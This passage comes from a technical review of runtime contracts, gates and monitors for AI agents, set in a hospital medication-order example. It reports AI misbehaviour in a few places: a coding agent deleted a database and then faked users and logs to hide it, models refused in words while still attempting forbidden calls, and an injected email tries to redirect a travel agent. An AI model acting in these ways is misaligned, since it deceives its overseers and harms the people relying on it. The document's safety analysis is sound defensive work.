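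A rule such as "the agent eventually confirms each refund" stays active for the whole session, even if no confirmation comes. ContrAgent reminds the agent of unfinished duties when the session ends, and the contract fails if the agent still does nothing. This is enough for a refund, but an alert about a patient with sepsis can't wait for the end of a session. A rule that uses "next" doesn't help either, because "next" means the agent's next action, which could be an hour away. ContrAgent can measure elapsed time, which C1 requires, but Xiao and colleagues describe this as an addition to the software, outside their formal model.

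The test of live enforcement used 40 tasks from each of seven domains in SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures. "Success" is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden tasks that it did not complete.

| Condition | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Model without the procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
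| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety fell from 94% to 45% under the prompt but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent. This is good evidence for enforcing contracts outside the model. ContrAgent's success rate still fell to 68%, because a monitor that blocks bad actions doesn't make a weak agent competent.

When Xiao and colleagues replayed old sessions, the contract library caught about 75% of 5,435 unsafe recordings from many models. For the model in the main live test, it caught 55% of 95 unsafe recordings. They attribute the misses to rules missing from the library, because correcting the most influential reading of the traces barely changed the result. The sampled tasks may explain some of the gap between these rates and the live test's 98%, but that figure should not be taken as a general detection rate.

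### Safety contracts for a robot's task

ContrAgent loads its contracts before the agent starts. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which generates a new contract for each command to a robot. SafeGate takes a command, such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter", and descriptions of the room, the people and the robot. A language model checks these for physical, psychological and operational hazards, and for hazards that the finished task might leave behind. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a human-written template containing conditions that prevent it.

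A fixed set of rules makes the decision. The gate rejects a command if it involves a severe hazard that no condition can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone. It defers if critical information is missing, such as the daughter's age, or if no template fits a hazard. Otherwise it authorises the task and combines the templates' conditions into a contract with three parts. For the coffee, these might be:

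- A guard, which must hold before a particular action. The cup must have a lid before the robot lifts it.
- An invariant, which must hold in every state. The cup stays upright.
- An abort condition, which describes a danger that should never arise. A child is within half a metre of the robot's moving arm.

The system first simulates the plan symbolically and checks each step against the contract. During the task, it checks guards and abort conditions before each action, then invariants and abort conditions afterwards. Any violation halts the robot. The halt is absorbing, meaning that the monitor rejects all later actions, whatever the planner proposes. But a check made after an action can detect harm only once it has happened. If the cup tips while the arm is moving, the halt may come after the spill. The most serious hazards therefore need guards, which are checked before the robot acts.

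Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 synthetic commands. SafeGate accepted none of the 100 unsafe commands and 77 of the 83 safe ones. Two earlier constraint-based systems accepted 26 and 39 of the unsafe commands. GPT-4o with a custom prompt also accepted no unsafe commands, but only 43 of the safe ones. The remaining commands were ambiguous, and SafeGate asked for clarification on only 28% of them, which Obi and colleagues say needs further work.

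These results concern the decision to start a task. In a further 30 simulated scenarios, SafeGate blocked every hazardous command before it ran, so the runtime monitor had nothing to stop. The tests on a physical robot did exercise the monitor, but the paper describes their results only qualitatively and gives no figure for how often the monitor halts a robot in time.

SafeGate also depends on the language model at the start, when the model produces the hazard report. If the model identifies no hazard and flags no missing information, the rules authorise the command by default. The decision is deterministic given the report, but the model can overlook a hazard or missing information.

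### When stopping is itself hazardous

An absorbing halt suits a robot that has put the coffee down better than one that is holding the cup over a child or blocking a corridor during a fire. Before choosing "halt" as a fallback, engineers need to ask what would happen in each state if the system never took another action.

Software agents face the same problem when a task has several steps. Suppose the hospital agent is switching a patient from one antibiotic to another. It cancels the first order at 09:14, when its list is 14 minutes old, and tries to commit the second at 09:16. The gate holds the new order because the list is now too old. Both decisions follow the rules, but the patient has no antibiotic order until a clinician responds.

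The engineers could make the gate check the whole switch before allowing the cancellation, or make the ordering system carry out either both steps together or neither. They could also reverse the two steps, though the patient would then briefly have two active orders. An analyst who checks the timing and sequence of the gate's own commands, as STPA requires, could find this problem before the system runs.

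### A simple controller that takes over

Control engineers address the problem of stopping with an older design called the Simplex architecture. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, while a simpler, thoroughly verified one stands by. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

Aviation uses the same pattern under the name "run-time assurance". The current guidance from the standards body ASTM is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which replaced a 2017 edition. It is meant for functions that engineers cannot certify by traditional methods, including those that use machine learning. Its architecture surrounds the unproven function with an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. These parts must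 meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Developers can then change the unproven function after certification with less need to modify the approval.

One of the standard's worked examples is a system that prevents an aircraft from hitting the ground. Such a system generally predicts the flight path, compares it with the terrain and takes over in time to pull up. How early it must take over depends on the recovery manoeuvre. An aircraft that climbs slowly needs an earlier takeover, so engineers need to know what the recovery function can do before they set the monitor's limit.

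An AI agent that works through software usually lacks two things that make this possible. The first is a predictive model. Engineers can calculate how far an aircraft will sink before it starts to climb, but they have no comparable model of how a patient's condition will change while a medical order is delayed. The second is a fallback that works whatever the mistake was. Climbing takes an aircraft away from the ground regardless of why it was too low, but the right fallback for an agent depends on the action. After a harmful email has been sent, there may be no safe state to return to.

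ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function. The clinician who answers the gate's alert has this role, and the hospital should check, as engineers do for a climb, whether the clinician can put things right in the time available. If a patient can safely wait 30 minutes and the night staff sometimes take 45, the recovery function is inadequate however well the gate works.

### When several gates act on one order

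A hospital would probably have more than one contract. Schneider shows that if each gate can only allow or stop an action, the system obeys all the rules together, whichever gate checks first. More gates block more orders, but they cannot invalidate each other's checks.

This fails when a gate can change an action. *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies purchasing agents with three gates, which check the agent's authority, the budget and the quality of the data. The data gate can replace a bad value with a trusted one. Suppose an agent orders 100 units because it has misread the price as €2. The authority gate approves the €200 order, since the agent may spend up to €500. The data gate then corrects the price to €8. The order now costs €800, which is over the agent's limit, but the authority gate approved it at €200.

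Besanson's remedy is to make all corrections first, then run every gate again on the final action. The proof that this works requires, among other things, that the corrections end and that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. In the hospital, the same problem would arise if a gate replaced a prescribed drug with an equivalent from the pharmacy's stock, because a check for interactions with the original drug would not be reliable for the substitute.

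The sequence of corrections can also affect the outcome. Suppose the budget gate can reduce a purchase order to fit a budget of €400. If it runs before the price correction, it calculates a cost of €200 and changes nothing, so the order costs €800 once the price is corrected. If it runs afterwards, it reduces the order to 50 units, which cost €400. In Besanson's tests of two such corrections, the sequence changed the outcome in 86 of 243 combinations of prices, quantities and budgets. A final check would catch the €800 order, but it would hold the order rather than reduce it to fit the budget.

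These tests used simulated orders and no language model. They show that gates can interfere with each other, but not how often this happens in practice. Gates that share a clock or a database can also fail together, which affects how much risk reduction should be credited to each one. The tests did not cover this problem.

### A proof for each action

All of these gates contain rules, such as C1's 15-minute limit, that someone wrote in advance to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes replacing such rules with a proof for each action. The contract states what must remain true, and the agent must prove that its next tool call will keep it true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid. The untrusted agent does the part that may be hard, which is finding the proof,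 and the Airlock has the comparatively easy task of checking it.

The main example is an AI travel agent that has a budget of €2,000, must book only well-rated hotels, and may send a passport only to the consulate. If a malicious email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, there is no valid proof that the contract allows it, so the passport isn't sent, even if the Airlock doesn't recognise the email as an attack.

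The statement to prove comes from a model of each tool. Let D(i, s, s′) mean that a call with input i, starting in state s, could put the system into state s′ during or after the call. If C(s′) means that s′ satisfies the contract, the agent must prove

D(i, s, s′) ⇒ C(s′) for every s′.

It must prove this for every starting state s that satisfies the contract and is consistent with what the agent can see. It must also show that the model covers the call, because otherwise there would be no s′ and the statement would be trivially true.

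Applied to the hospital, this would expose the gap in C1. Suppose the contract required that the medication list behind each order had not changed since the agent fetched it. At 09:12, the agent has a list from 09:00. An accurate model would include the possibility that a doctor has changed the record since then, so the agent could not prove that the order was safe. Fetching the list again would not be enough, because a doctor could still change it just before the order went through. The agent could prove the order safe if the ordering tool committed it only when the list's version number was still the same.

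Ciliberto and colleagues handle delay in a similar way. While the agent prepares its proof, the Airlock keeps running a control routine that reads the state and can act on its own. The proof must cover a stated number of control steps, and the Airlock does not run the call if more steps pass before the call is ready. The routine can also close the contract before a deadline, for example by refunding money the Airlock has held since the start. This is similar to an aircraft's recovery function, and it works because the parties have agreed in advance on a safe way to finish, but a hospital has no equivalent of a refund for a patient who needs treatment.

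The guarantee is a mathematical theorem that holds even for a malicious agent, but it assumes that the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the models of the tools are correct. If a tool's model leaves out the possibility of another doctor changing the record, the agent can produce a valid proof for a dangerous order. Some clauses also depend on judgement. In the travel example, an AI model chosen in advance rates the hotels, and the contract treats its ratings as true.

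### Assumptions that a monitor cannot see

The gate observes the agent's actions directly, but it may depend on other software for information about the surroundings, which a contract's assumptions describe. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) considers this problem. Engineers verify the guarantee before deployment and monitor the assumption while the system runs, so that the system either keeps its guarantee or raises an alarm. However, the monitor receives the input only after a software library has processed it.

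Their example is a program that calculates distance travelled from a stream of GPS points. Each point should be on its own line, with a time, a latitude and a longitude. One version of the program reads each line and uses its first three numbers. If the source stops sending line breaks, all the points arrive as a single line and the program uses only the first point. The numbers it uses are all within the permitted range, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the calculated distance is wrong.

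A second version reads one number at a time and is unaffected by missing line breaks. But if a new sensor adds altitude to each point, this version reads altitudes as times. The monitor would probably detect this, because the values would soon break the rules for times and coordinates. The first version would ignore the altitude. Two programs with the same contract can therefore miss different failures of the same assumption. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest adding redundant information to the input, such as the total number of points, so the monitor can detect missing ones.

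C1's assumption about timestamps has the same weakness. Suppose the software between the record and the gate keeps a copy of each list to save time, and stamps the copy with its delivery time. The gate could check for missing or future timestamps and find nothing wrong. To test the assumption, engineers could change a test patient's record every few minutes and measure how long each change takes to reach the gate.

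The other assumption, that no order can bypass the gate, is even harder to monitor from the gate, because the gate has no record of orders that bypass it. The hospital can check for orders that appear in the ordering system's log but not in the gate's. A nightly check would reveal a bypass, but the patient might already have taken the drug.

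## What do tests show about contracts in use?

In many published tests of behavioural contracts, the contract's designers also wrote the test cases. Such a test can show that the software applies its rules correctly, but it is much weaker evidence of how many dangerous actions the rules would miss, or whether the contract makes anyone safer. Answering those questions requires independently written test cases, a fair comparison and a measure of harm, and studies rarely have all three.

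### Agent Behavioral Contracts

Bhardwaj tested the four-part contract on written scripts and on live models. The scripts form a benchmark of 200 scenarios, each with five to eight agent steps and the violations already marked. The software found every violation, but the scripts supplied the facts it needed. For example, if an agent had leaked personal data, the software only had to read a field in the script that recorded the leak. Bhardwaj acknowledges this circularity. The result shows that the software follows its specification, but not whether anything could detect the leak from an agent's actual words.

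The live tests included 1,980 sessions, 420 of them in the main comparison. In that comparison, seven models from six vendors each ran 30 sessions with the contract and 30 without, on 10 financial-advice tasks that Bhardwaj designed. Only the agents with the contract had its rules in their prompt, and the software had them revise any reply that broke a soft rule. A small language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the replies in both groups against the same 12 rules.

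| Range across the seven models | With the contract | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-rule checks passed | 88–100% | 84–100% |
| Soft violations per six-turn session | 5.2–6.8 | 0.0–0.3 |

For five of the seven models, the contract made no statistically significant difference to hard compliance. It raised compliance by about 3 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6 and by about 4 points for Mistral Large 3. The software did not block or correct hard violations, so these gains may come just from telling the models the rules. A third group with the rules in the prompt but no monitor would have tested this.

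A useful comparison of violations applies one detector to both the contracted and uncontracted transcripts, because an agent with no detector misses every violation by definition. Bhardwaj did this by replaying the uncontracted sessions through the evaluator, and the right-hand column of the table gives the result. Bhardwaj regards the soft violations as the main finding, and argues that contracts reveal violations that uncontracted agents "miss entirely", much as a test suite reveals existing bugs. If that were right, the replay should have found those violations in the uncontracted sessions.

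At face value, the results mean that the agents broke more soft rules after being told about them. But the replay may have counted something different. For Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o-mini, the results list no soft violations without a contract, yet soft compliance slightly below 100%. The two figures cannot both be right if they count the same checks. Either way, the 5.2 to 6.8 violations per session are poor evidence that contracts expose hidden failures.

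GPT-5.2 averaged 6.07 violations per session, about one per turn, with almost no variation between sessions. The judge could have marked the same rule as broken in nearly every reply, which would produce this pattern. The fault could lie with the agent, the rule or the judge.

Another experiment removed the recovery mechanism. The paper's overall reliability score fell by about 0.2, but that score includes recovery success. The number of soft violations stayed the same to the last reported digit for all four models in the experiment. This is surprising because Bhardwaj describes the sessions as independent, and separate runs of an unpredictable system seldom match so exactly. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that recovery made the replies more compliant.

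In the tests, the default content filter on Microsoft's Azure service, which hosted the models, blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions when the prompt contained the contract. Words such as "prohibited" and "violated constraints" triggered the filter. Bhardwaj switched to a less restrictive filter and softened the wording. A hospital that adds a contract to a system with other safeguards would need to check for similar interference.

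### How much testing does (p, δ, k)-satisfaction need?

Bhardwaj's standard for an unpredictable agent, (p, δ, k)-satisfaction, sets a minimum probability p, a tolerance δ for soft rules and a recovery window of k steps. The choice of δ can determine whether the agent must correct a broken soft rule. The reported figures imply that the financial contract had six hard rules and six soft ones. An agent that breaks one soft rule satisfies five of the six, or 83%. If δ is 0.1, compliance must return to at least 90% within k steps, so the agent must correct the lapse. If δ is 0.2, the threshold is 80%, and the agent may break the same soft rule on every turn without having to recover.

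For hard rules, p is the probability that a whole session passes without a breach. Bhardwaj's results of 88–100% are instead the share of individual checks that each agent passed. Mistral Large 3 passed 88% of its checks but averaged 4.23 hard breaches per session. Even if those breaches were concentrated in as few sessions as possible, at least four of its 30 sessions contained one. At most 87% of its sessions were therefore free of hard breaches, well below the 99% that Bhardwaj suggests.

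A perfect record over 30 sessions would not establish 0.99 either. If the true probability of a clean session were only 0.91, an agent would still get through 30 independent sessions without a breach about 6% of the time. To support p = 0.99 with 95% confidence, an agent needs n clean sessions in a row, where

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives n = 299. Bhardwaj's 30 sessions also repeated the same 10 tasks three times, so they carry less information than 30 unrelated ones.

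Even a well-supported p would measure only compliance, which depends on the rules as much as on the agent. Bhardwaj warns that a contract with a few shallow rules can produce high scores and a false sense of security. The financial tests involved no real customers, so there were no losses to count. In the constructed medication-order example, H1 can occur while C1 holds, so the hospital would learn more by counting how many committed orders were based on a list that had changed since the agent fetched it.

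### A baseline with a detector

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, made a fairer comparison. They ran six models with no contract, with a contract that silently recorded violations, and with a contract that also blocked forbidden tool calls and removed personal data from the results. They scored all three groups by the same rules, so violations by agents without enforcement were detected too. Each of six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and finance, had seven scenarios with requests for forbidden data and two with legitimate requests. Varying the prompts and repeating the runs produced 17,420 usable results.

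Enforcement had no detectable effect on how often agents attempted a forbidden call, although the study could have missed a change of less than about 10 percentage points. The agents learned of the contract only when it blocked them. Enforcement did reduce leaks, in which an agent attempted a forbidden call and personal data appeared in its reply. Under a neutral prompt, leaks fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model.

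A leak is much closer to harm than a broken rule is, so this is better evidence that enforcement helps. But leaks continued even in GLM-4.7, which had the largest reduction. It leaked in 57% of runs on average across the three groups, which implies that about a third of its runs leaked with enforcement on.

The rules also flagged 147 of 3,887 legitimate runs, or 3.8%, and 92 of these came from DeepSeek V3.2. Not all of these flags were clear mistakes. In one run, the agent checked the single setting the user had asked about, then requested the whole configuration file. Cartagena and Teixeira developed the contract software, the simulated tools and the scenarios, some of which they adapted from an existing benchmark. The rates therefore describe their test set and are weak evidence of how often agents would leak data in ordinary use.

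### Mandatory gates or a weighted score

A contract with several checks needs a way to combine them. Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes a Runtime Assurance Contract, which has six parts:

- limits on what the agent may do without review
- rules for which component may do which task
- a policy for the next step, such as retrying, escalating or stopping
- named human reviewers, with their deadlines and capacity
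- a record of the evidence at each step
- a set of mandatory gates.

Each gate returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if every applicable gate passes. The contract fails closed, since an unknown result blocks the action. In Zabolotnii's example, which is close to the hospital's, an agent prepares a medication order using an out-of-date list, fails the gate for fresh context and has to refresh the list. A qualified clinician must then review the order, and if none is available in time, the agent must wait or stop.

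The alternative is a weighted score. Let mᵢ be the risk signal from detector i, let wᵢ be its weight, and let τ be the threshold for refusal. The agent may act if

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ < τ.

Under this rule, low risk on one signal can offset high risk on another. Zabolotnii cites a software vendor's introductory example, which quarantines a message when three weighted probabilities add up to 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for someone's login details scores 0.38 if the other signals are zero, so it gets through.

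Zabolotnii proves when the two rules agree. Suppose every detector gives either 0 or 1, both rules read the same detectors, all weights and the threshold are positive, and each detector fires alone in at least one case. The rules then make the same decision in every case exactly when

τ ≤ the smallest weight.

If no detector fires, the score is 0 and both rules allow the action. If the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight, any detector that fires is enough to reach it, so both rules refuse. But if some detector's weight is below the threshold and only that detector fires, the score allows the action and the gates refuse it. For instance, if the hospital gave "list too old" a weight of 0.30 and refused orders at 0.6, the score would allow an order whose only fault was an old list.

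A weighted score can be as strict as a set of gates, but only if its settings stop one signal from offsetting another. Gates make this strictness harder to lose by accident, and a refusal shows which gate failed. Gates still depend on the accuracy of their detectors. The proof also does not cover detectors that return probabilities, such as the vendor's. With those, someone would have to choose a threshold for each gate.

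### Cases that the gate's author did not write

Zabolotnii compared the rules on an agent that proposes changes to computer files. The main test set had 174 constructed cases, 87 with a fault and 87 matched harmless controls. An earlier version of the paper had reported 280 cases, but an internal review found that most were near-duplicates, so Zabolotnii rebuilt the set and corrected the paper in October 2026. In the first run on the new set, the gates missed seven faults. Zabolotnii then revised the gates and reran the test.

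Zabolotnii had a model from another vendor write a second set of cases to find out how much the result depended on using cases from the gate's author. He gave the model the policy and a public description of three gates, but not the gates' code, the earlier cases or any results. The model produced 79 faults and 45 controls.

| Rule | Faults passed, first run | Faults passed, revised gates | Faults passed, blind set |
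|---|---|---|---|
| Every gate must pass | 7 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 35 of 79 |
| Weighted score, vendor's example settings | 80 of 87 | 80 of 87 | 78 of 79 |
| Weighted score, best settings in hindsight | 7 of 87 | 0 of 87 | 35 of 79 |

The revised gates caught every fault that had guided their revision, but let through 44% of faults from another source. The well-tuned score let through exactly the same faults. No method of combining signals can catch a fault that no detector notices. The gates also wrongly refused 2 of the 87 harmless controls in the revised test and 1 of the 45 in the blind test.

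Zabolotnii examined all 35 faults that got through. Two were artefacts of the test software, 11 contained dummy passwords that the detector ignores on purpose, and six were the job of another check that the test did not include. The detectors were meant to catch the remaining 16. Excluding the 17 faults they were not meant to catch, the detectors missed 16 of 62, or 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%).

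The rate of 16 of 62 measures how well the detectors do the job their author gave them. Faults outside that job can still do damage, so an assessor should also ask which other check covers the six that fall outside it and confirm that the check works. Neither rate predicts how often the gates would fail in use, because each case represents a different kind of fault and some kinds may be far more common than others. Other researchers cannot rerun this test because the code for the original gates is private.

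Two smaller tests covered decisions that unfold over time. In 18 scripted sequences, the full contract made every expected decision, whereas a version that used only the current state of the gates made 12 of them. The difference came from cases such as an approval that no longer applied because the proposed action had changed. Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected answers, so this is a consistency check.

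The other test had 24 episodes with 72 attempted actions, all written by a language model. Two model judges labelled every attempt identically, and the contract matched all 72 labels. A conventional system that Zabolotnii had built separately to follow the same policy did too, so the test showed no advantage for the contract. The judges' agreement is only weak evidence that the labels are correct, because both judges came from the same model family and may share errors. In an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two copies of one model both failed on 90% of the tasks that either failed.

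### Failures behind good average accuracy

Ahmed (2025), in *Designing Safety Specifications for Clinical AI*, applied contracts to models that predict how long a patient will stay in hospital. These are ordinary statistical models, not language models. Ahmed tested them on records from a single hospital in the MIMIC-IV database and on a second group of patients from several hospitals.

The contracts covered the input data, the predictions and the model's performance across many patients. They required, for example, that the data be complete and come from the right point in the patient's stay, that the number of alerts stay within a limit, and that performance be similar for different groups of patients. Ahmed found three kinds of hazard that the usual accuracy measures could miss:

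- The model's typical error was acceptable, but its stated ranges contained the true length of stay far too rarely. A bed manager who saw "three to five days" would have been too confident in it.
- The predicted probabilities matched how often events happened, but the model still raised too many alerts. If 400 of 1,000 patients really have a 30% risk and the alert threshold is 20%, staff receive 400 alerts, however accurate the probabilities are.
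- Performance differed between groups of patients, and the gaps varied from one dataset to the other.

Simple remedies often restored compliance without making the predictions less accurate. Ahmed widened the ranges, changed the alert threshold or the set of patients who could trigger alerts, and recalibrated the probabilities. In other cases the contract showed the hospital needed a better model or a different policy. The simple remedies also have drawbacks, because a range wide enough to be reliable may be too wide for planning beds, and a higher alert threshold means some patients at risk no longer trigger an alert.

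The study relates contracts to clinical problems more closely than a test on scripted conversations can, but stored records cannot show whether patients would have fared better. Many of these contracts also work differently from C1. A gate can check a single order when the agent submits it, but one wrong prediction range does not show that the model's ranges are unreliable. Showing that requires data from many patients, so the fallback has to apply to the whole model, for example by withdrawing it until engineers have recalibrated it.

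### Would enforcement have prevented past incidents?

Ng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, collected 52 public incidents involving language models and AI agents from March 2016 to January 2026. They judged that a working safeguard outside the model could have fully prevented 40 of them and reduced the harm in 11. They attributed only one incident mainly to the model's goals, and it involved CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy.

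Ng and colleagues use "contract" broadly to include restricted environments, permission checks, output filters and human approval, which stop dangerous actions. Their contracts also require evidence before the system accepts a task as complete, so a coding agent would have to supply a passing test run rather than just report success. In a separate review of 12 agent systems and test environments, they found a requirement for such evidence documented in only two.

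They give several reasons for relying on enforcement rather than training. Training rewards an imperfect stand-in for what people want, so a model can learn to exploit the difference without anyone noticing, whereas breaking a formal rule leaves a visible violation. Training data is finite and can't cover everything users might ask for. A model's account of its own work may be false. Training is also a single layer that people can weaken, in some studies by retraining a model on about 10 harmless examples.

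The argument for contracts is strongest for actions that a simple rule can identify. Ng and colleagues describe a coding agent that deleted a database during a freeze on changes, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. A permission check would probably have prevented the deletion, and many engineers would have thought of that check beforehand. Errors like that of Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a refund policy, are harder to prevent because the safeguard would have had to recognise every statement about policy and compare it with the official text.

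After an agent deletes a database, it is easy to propose a rule against deleting databases. In hindsight the rule misses nothing, because we already know what it must catch. Before the incident, engineers would have had to choose that rule from many possible ones and accept the legitimate work it would block. Zabolotnii's gates missed 16 faults within their scope, even though Zabolotnii had written the policy and could test the gates before use.

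The survey also tests only one of the two remedies. It does not assess whether a better-trained model might also have prevented some of the 40 incidents. It also omits incidents that training did prevent, since a model's refusal to delete a database, for example, is rarely reported. Ng and colleagues treat the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern and do not claim to have proved what caused each incident.

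A more convincing study would give engineers only the information available before each incident and ask them to write a contract. Other people would then test the contract against the incident and a large set of legitimate actions. Until someone does this, the 40 incidents are best treated as a source of possible safeguards.

### What training contributes

Ng and colleagues also counted titles at three leading machine-learning conferences and estimated that papers on training for safety outnumbered papers on safeguards in deployment by a factor of 8 to 12. This suggests that researchers give enforcement less attention, but it isn't evidence that training works less well. Bhardwaj's models passed at least 84% of hard-rule checks without seeing the rules, and Bhardwaj credits training for much of this.

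Cartagena and Teixeira's results are more mixed. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other five models. It used no tools in 74% of runs, which accounts for much of its lead. When they used at least one tool, the six models avoided forbidden calls in only 11–24% of runs. Written refusals were also unreliable. Even with safety instructions in the prompt, models refused the request in their reply but had attempted the forbidden call in 219 runs.

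Still, those instructions reduced forbidden attempts by all six models, whereas enforcement had not detectably reduced them. GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 73% of runs, up from 31%. Anything that reduces attempts, whether training or a prompt, also helps when a gate is imperfect. If a gate misses a quarter of dangerous orders, halving the number of dangerous orders halves the number that get through, provided the remaining ones are no harder to catch.

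The objection that training data is finite applies to contracts too. A gate covers the faults its designers thought of, and Zabolotnii's blind test shows how far its performance can drop on faults someone else devised. Training can influence what a model does in situations that no rule covers. For example, a well-trained agent might ask a patient whether they have taken any painkillers at home and discover the ibuprofen that neither the medication list nor the gate could reveal. But training cannot guarantee that the hospital's agent will never commit an order based on a medication list more than 15 minutes old, so the hospital needs the gate for that.

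## How much risk reduction can a contract be credited with?

A hospital that installs the gate still has to decide how much safer the gate makes its patients. Credit is the risk reduction the hospital may claim for a control when it works out what risk remains. If it claims too much, it may drop another control that patients need.

### Where C1 ranks among hazard controls

Safety engineers prefer some kinds of control to others before they calculate anything. The US Department of Defense gives an order of preference in its system safety standard, and the edition in force is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The 2012 text of *MIL-STD-882E* lists five kinds of measure, starting with the most effective. Engineers move down the list when the measures above are not feasible or do not reduce the risk enough. For the constructed medication-order example, the list might look like this:

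| Kind of measure | Hospital example |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard by design | The agent loses its write access and can only draft orders |
| Alter the design to reduce the risk | The record system sends the agent every change at once |
| Add engineered features or devices | C1's gate holds orders on lists more than 15 minutes old |
| Provide warning devices | The ordering screen shows staff how old the list is |
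| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | A written instruction tells staff to check the list's age |

Removing write access ranks above C1 because an agent that cannot reach the ordering system cannot commit an order on any list, whatever its prompt contains. The C1 gate, by contrast, has to work every time the agent submits an order on an old list, which requires a correct clock, a correct timestamp and no route around the gate.

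C1 in turn ranks above an instruction to staff, which works only if someone remembers it and has time to act. Under MIL-STD-882E, engineers cannot classify a hazard as eliminated by training or warnings, and they should avoid relying on procedures and training alone where an accident could kill someone.

Even removing write access does not eliminate H1, because a doctor must then sign the agent's drafts and may be relying on the same outdated list. At one minute per order, signing 1,000 orders a day would also take almost 17 hours of doctors' time, and urgent drugs would have to wait for a signature. The standard allows engineers to weigh cost and performance, so the hospital might withdraw write access only for the drugs with the most dangerous interactions and use the gate for the rest.

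The hospital can't tell from the ranking how much each measure reduces the risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the standard does little to define mitigation strategies for particular levels of risk.

### What a protective function has to show

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions, such as a valve that opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Before crediting a function with reducing risk, engineers normally have to show that it is independent of the failure it guards against. If the computer that let the pressure rise also controls the valve, one fault could cause both failures. Engineers also have to state how often the function fails and provide strong enough evidence for that figure. Claiming that the valve fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed requires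 far more evidence than claiming that it fails once in every ten.

The gate is only partly independent of the agent. It has its own code and clock, but its timestamps come from the same record system that supplies the agent's list.

The gate's failure probability is also harder to state than a valve's. MIL-STD-882E warns that the failure probability of a single software function "cannot be based on historical data". Engineers can estimate how fast a valve will wear out from other valves, whereas software fails whenever it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly. If the gate misses 1% of the old lists it receives, it would miss those same lists every time, rather than having a 1% chance of missing each one.

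The standard therefore sets the amount of analysis and testing by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. If an accident could kill, the most demanding class includes both software that acts with no possibility of intervention and software that leaves time for an independent mechanism to step in. For this class, engineers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. They can skip the code analysis if someone else must complete each command and there are independent backups.

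By analogy, adding C1 would not reduce the scrutiny the agent needs, but removing its write access might. The code analysis is a serious obstacle, because engineers can learn little about how a language model will behave by reading its code. Under the standard, engineers who do not complete the analysis required for the most demanding class must record the contribution to risk as high. A manager must then either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

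The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, describes the same difficulty more generally. The techniques used to build AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend, so developers cannot show compliance in the usual way and need alternative safety arguments. The guidance supplements standards such as IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety. It recommends a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences could be severe. It also extends configuration control (tracking every change to a system) to data, AI algorithms and third-party code.

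This is a good reason to keep AI out of the gate. C1's gate compares two times, so its engineers can follow conventional practice. If a contract relies on a language model to decide, say, whether a message is private, it needs one of the alternative arguments before it can be credited with much risk reduction.

### Counting the orders that get through

Suppose that the hospital's agent submits 1,000 orders a day and 2% of them use a list more than 15 minutes old. The gate then faces 20 demands a day. If it misses 1% of them, 0.2 orders a day get through, or about 73 a year. A pharmacist also reads each order before dispensing. The number of old-list orders that get past both controls each day is

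N × s × g × h,

where N is the number of orders, s is the share that use old lists, g is the share of those that the gate misses, and h is the share of the gate's misses that the pharmacist misses too.

| Controls in the constructed example | Old-list orders that get through each year |
|---|---|
| None | 7,300 |
| Gate only | 73 |
| Gate, and a pharmacist who catches 90% of its misses | About 7 |
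| Gate, and a pharmacist who reads the same old list and catches 10% | About 66 |

The last two rows could describe equally skilled pharmacists, but one has a current list and the other has a list that omits the warfarin, which leaves little chance of spotting the interaction. An audit showing that the pharmacist catches 90% of prescribing errors overall would not establish which row applies, because h concerns only the orders that the gate has already missed.

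A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats two or more controls at once. If the record system stamps an old copy of the list as new, the gate passes the order and the pharmacist may read the same copy.

Adding controls of the same kind does little about such faults. Suppose the hospital installs a second gate that also misses 1% of old lists. If the two fail independently, fewer than one order a year gets past both. But if a tenth of each gate's misses come from a shared cause, such as a faulty clock, about eight a year do, and the shared cause accounts for more than 90% of them.

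The frequency of demands also matters. IEC 61508 measures a function that acts more than once a year by its dangerous failures per hour, and its lowest integrity level requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours. With 20 demands a day and a 1% miss rate, the gate on its own misses an order every 120 hours on average, which is far too often for even that level.

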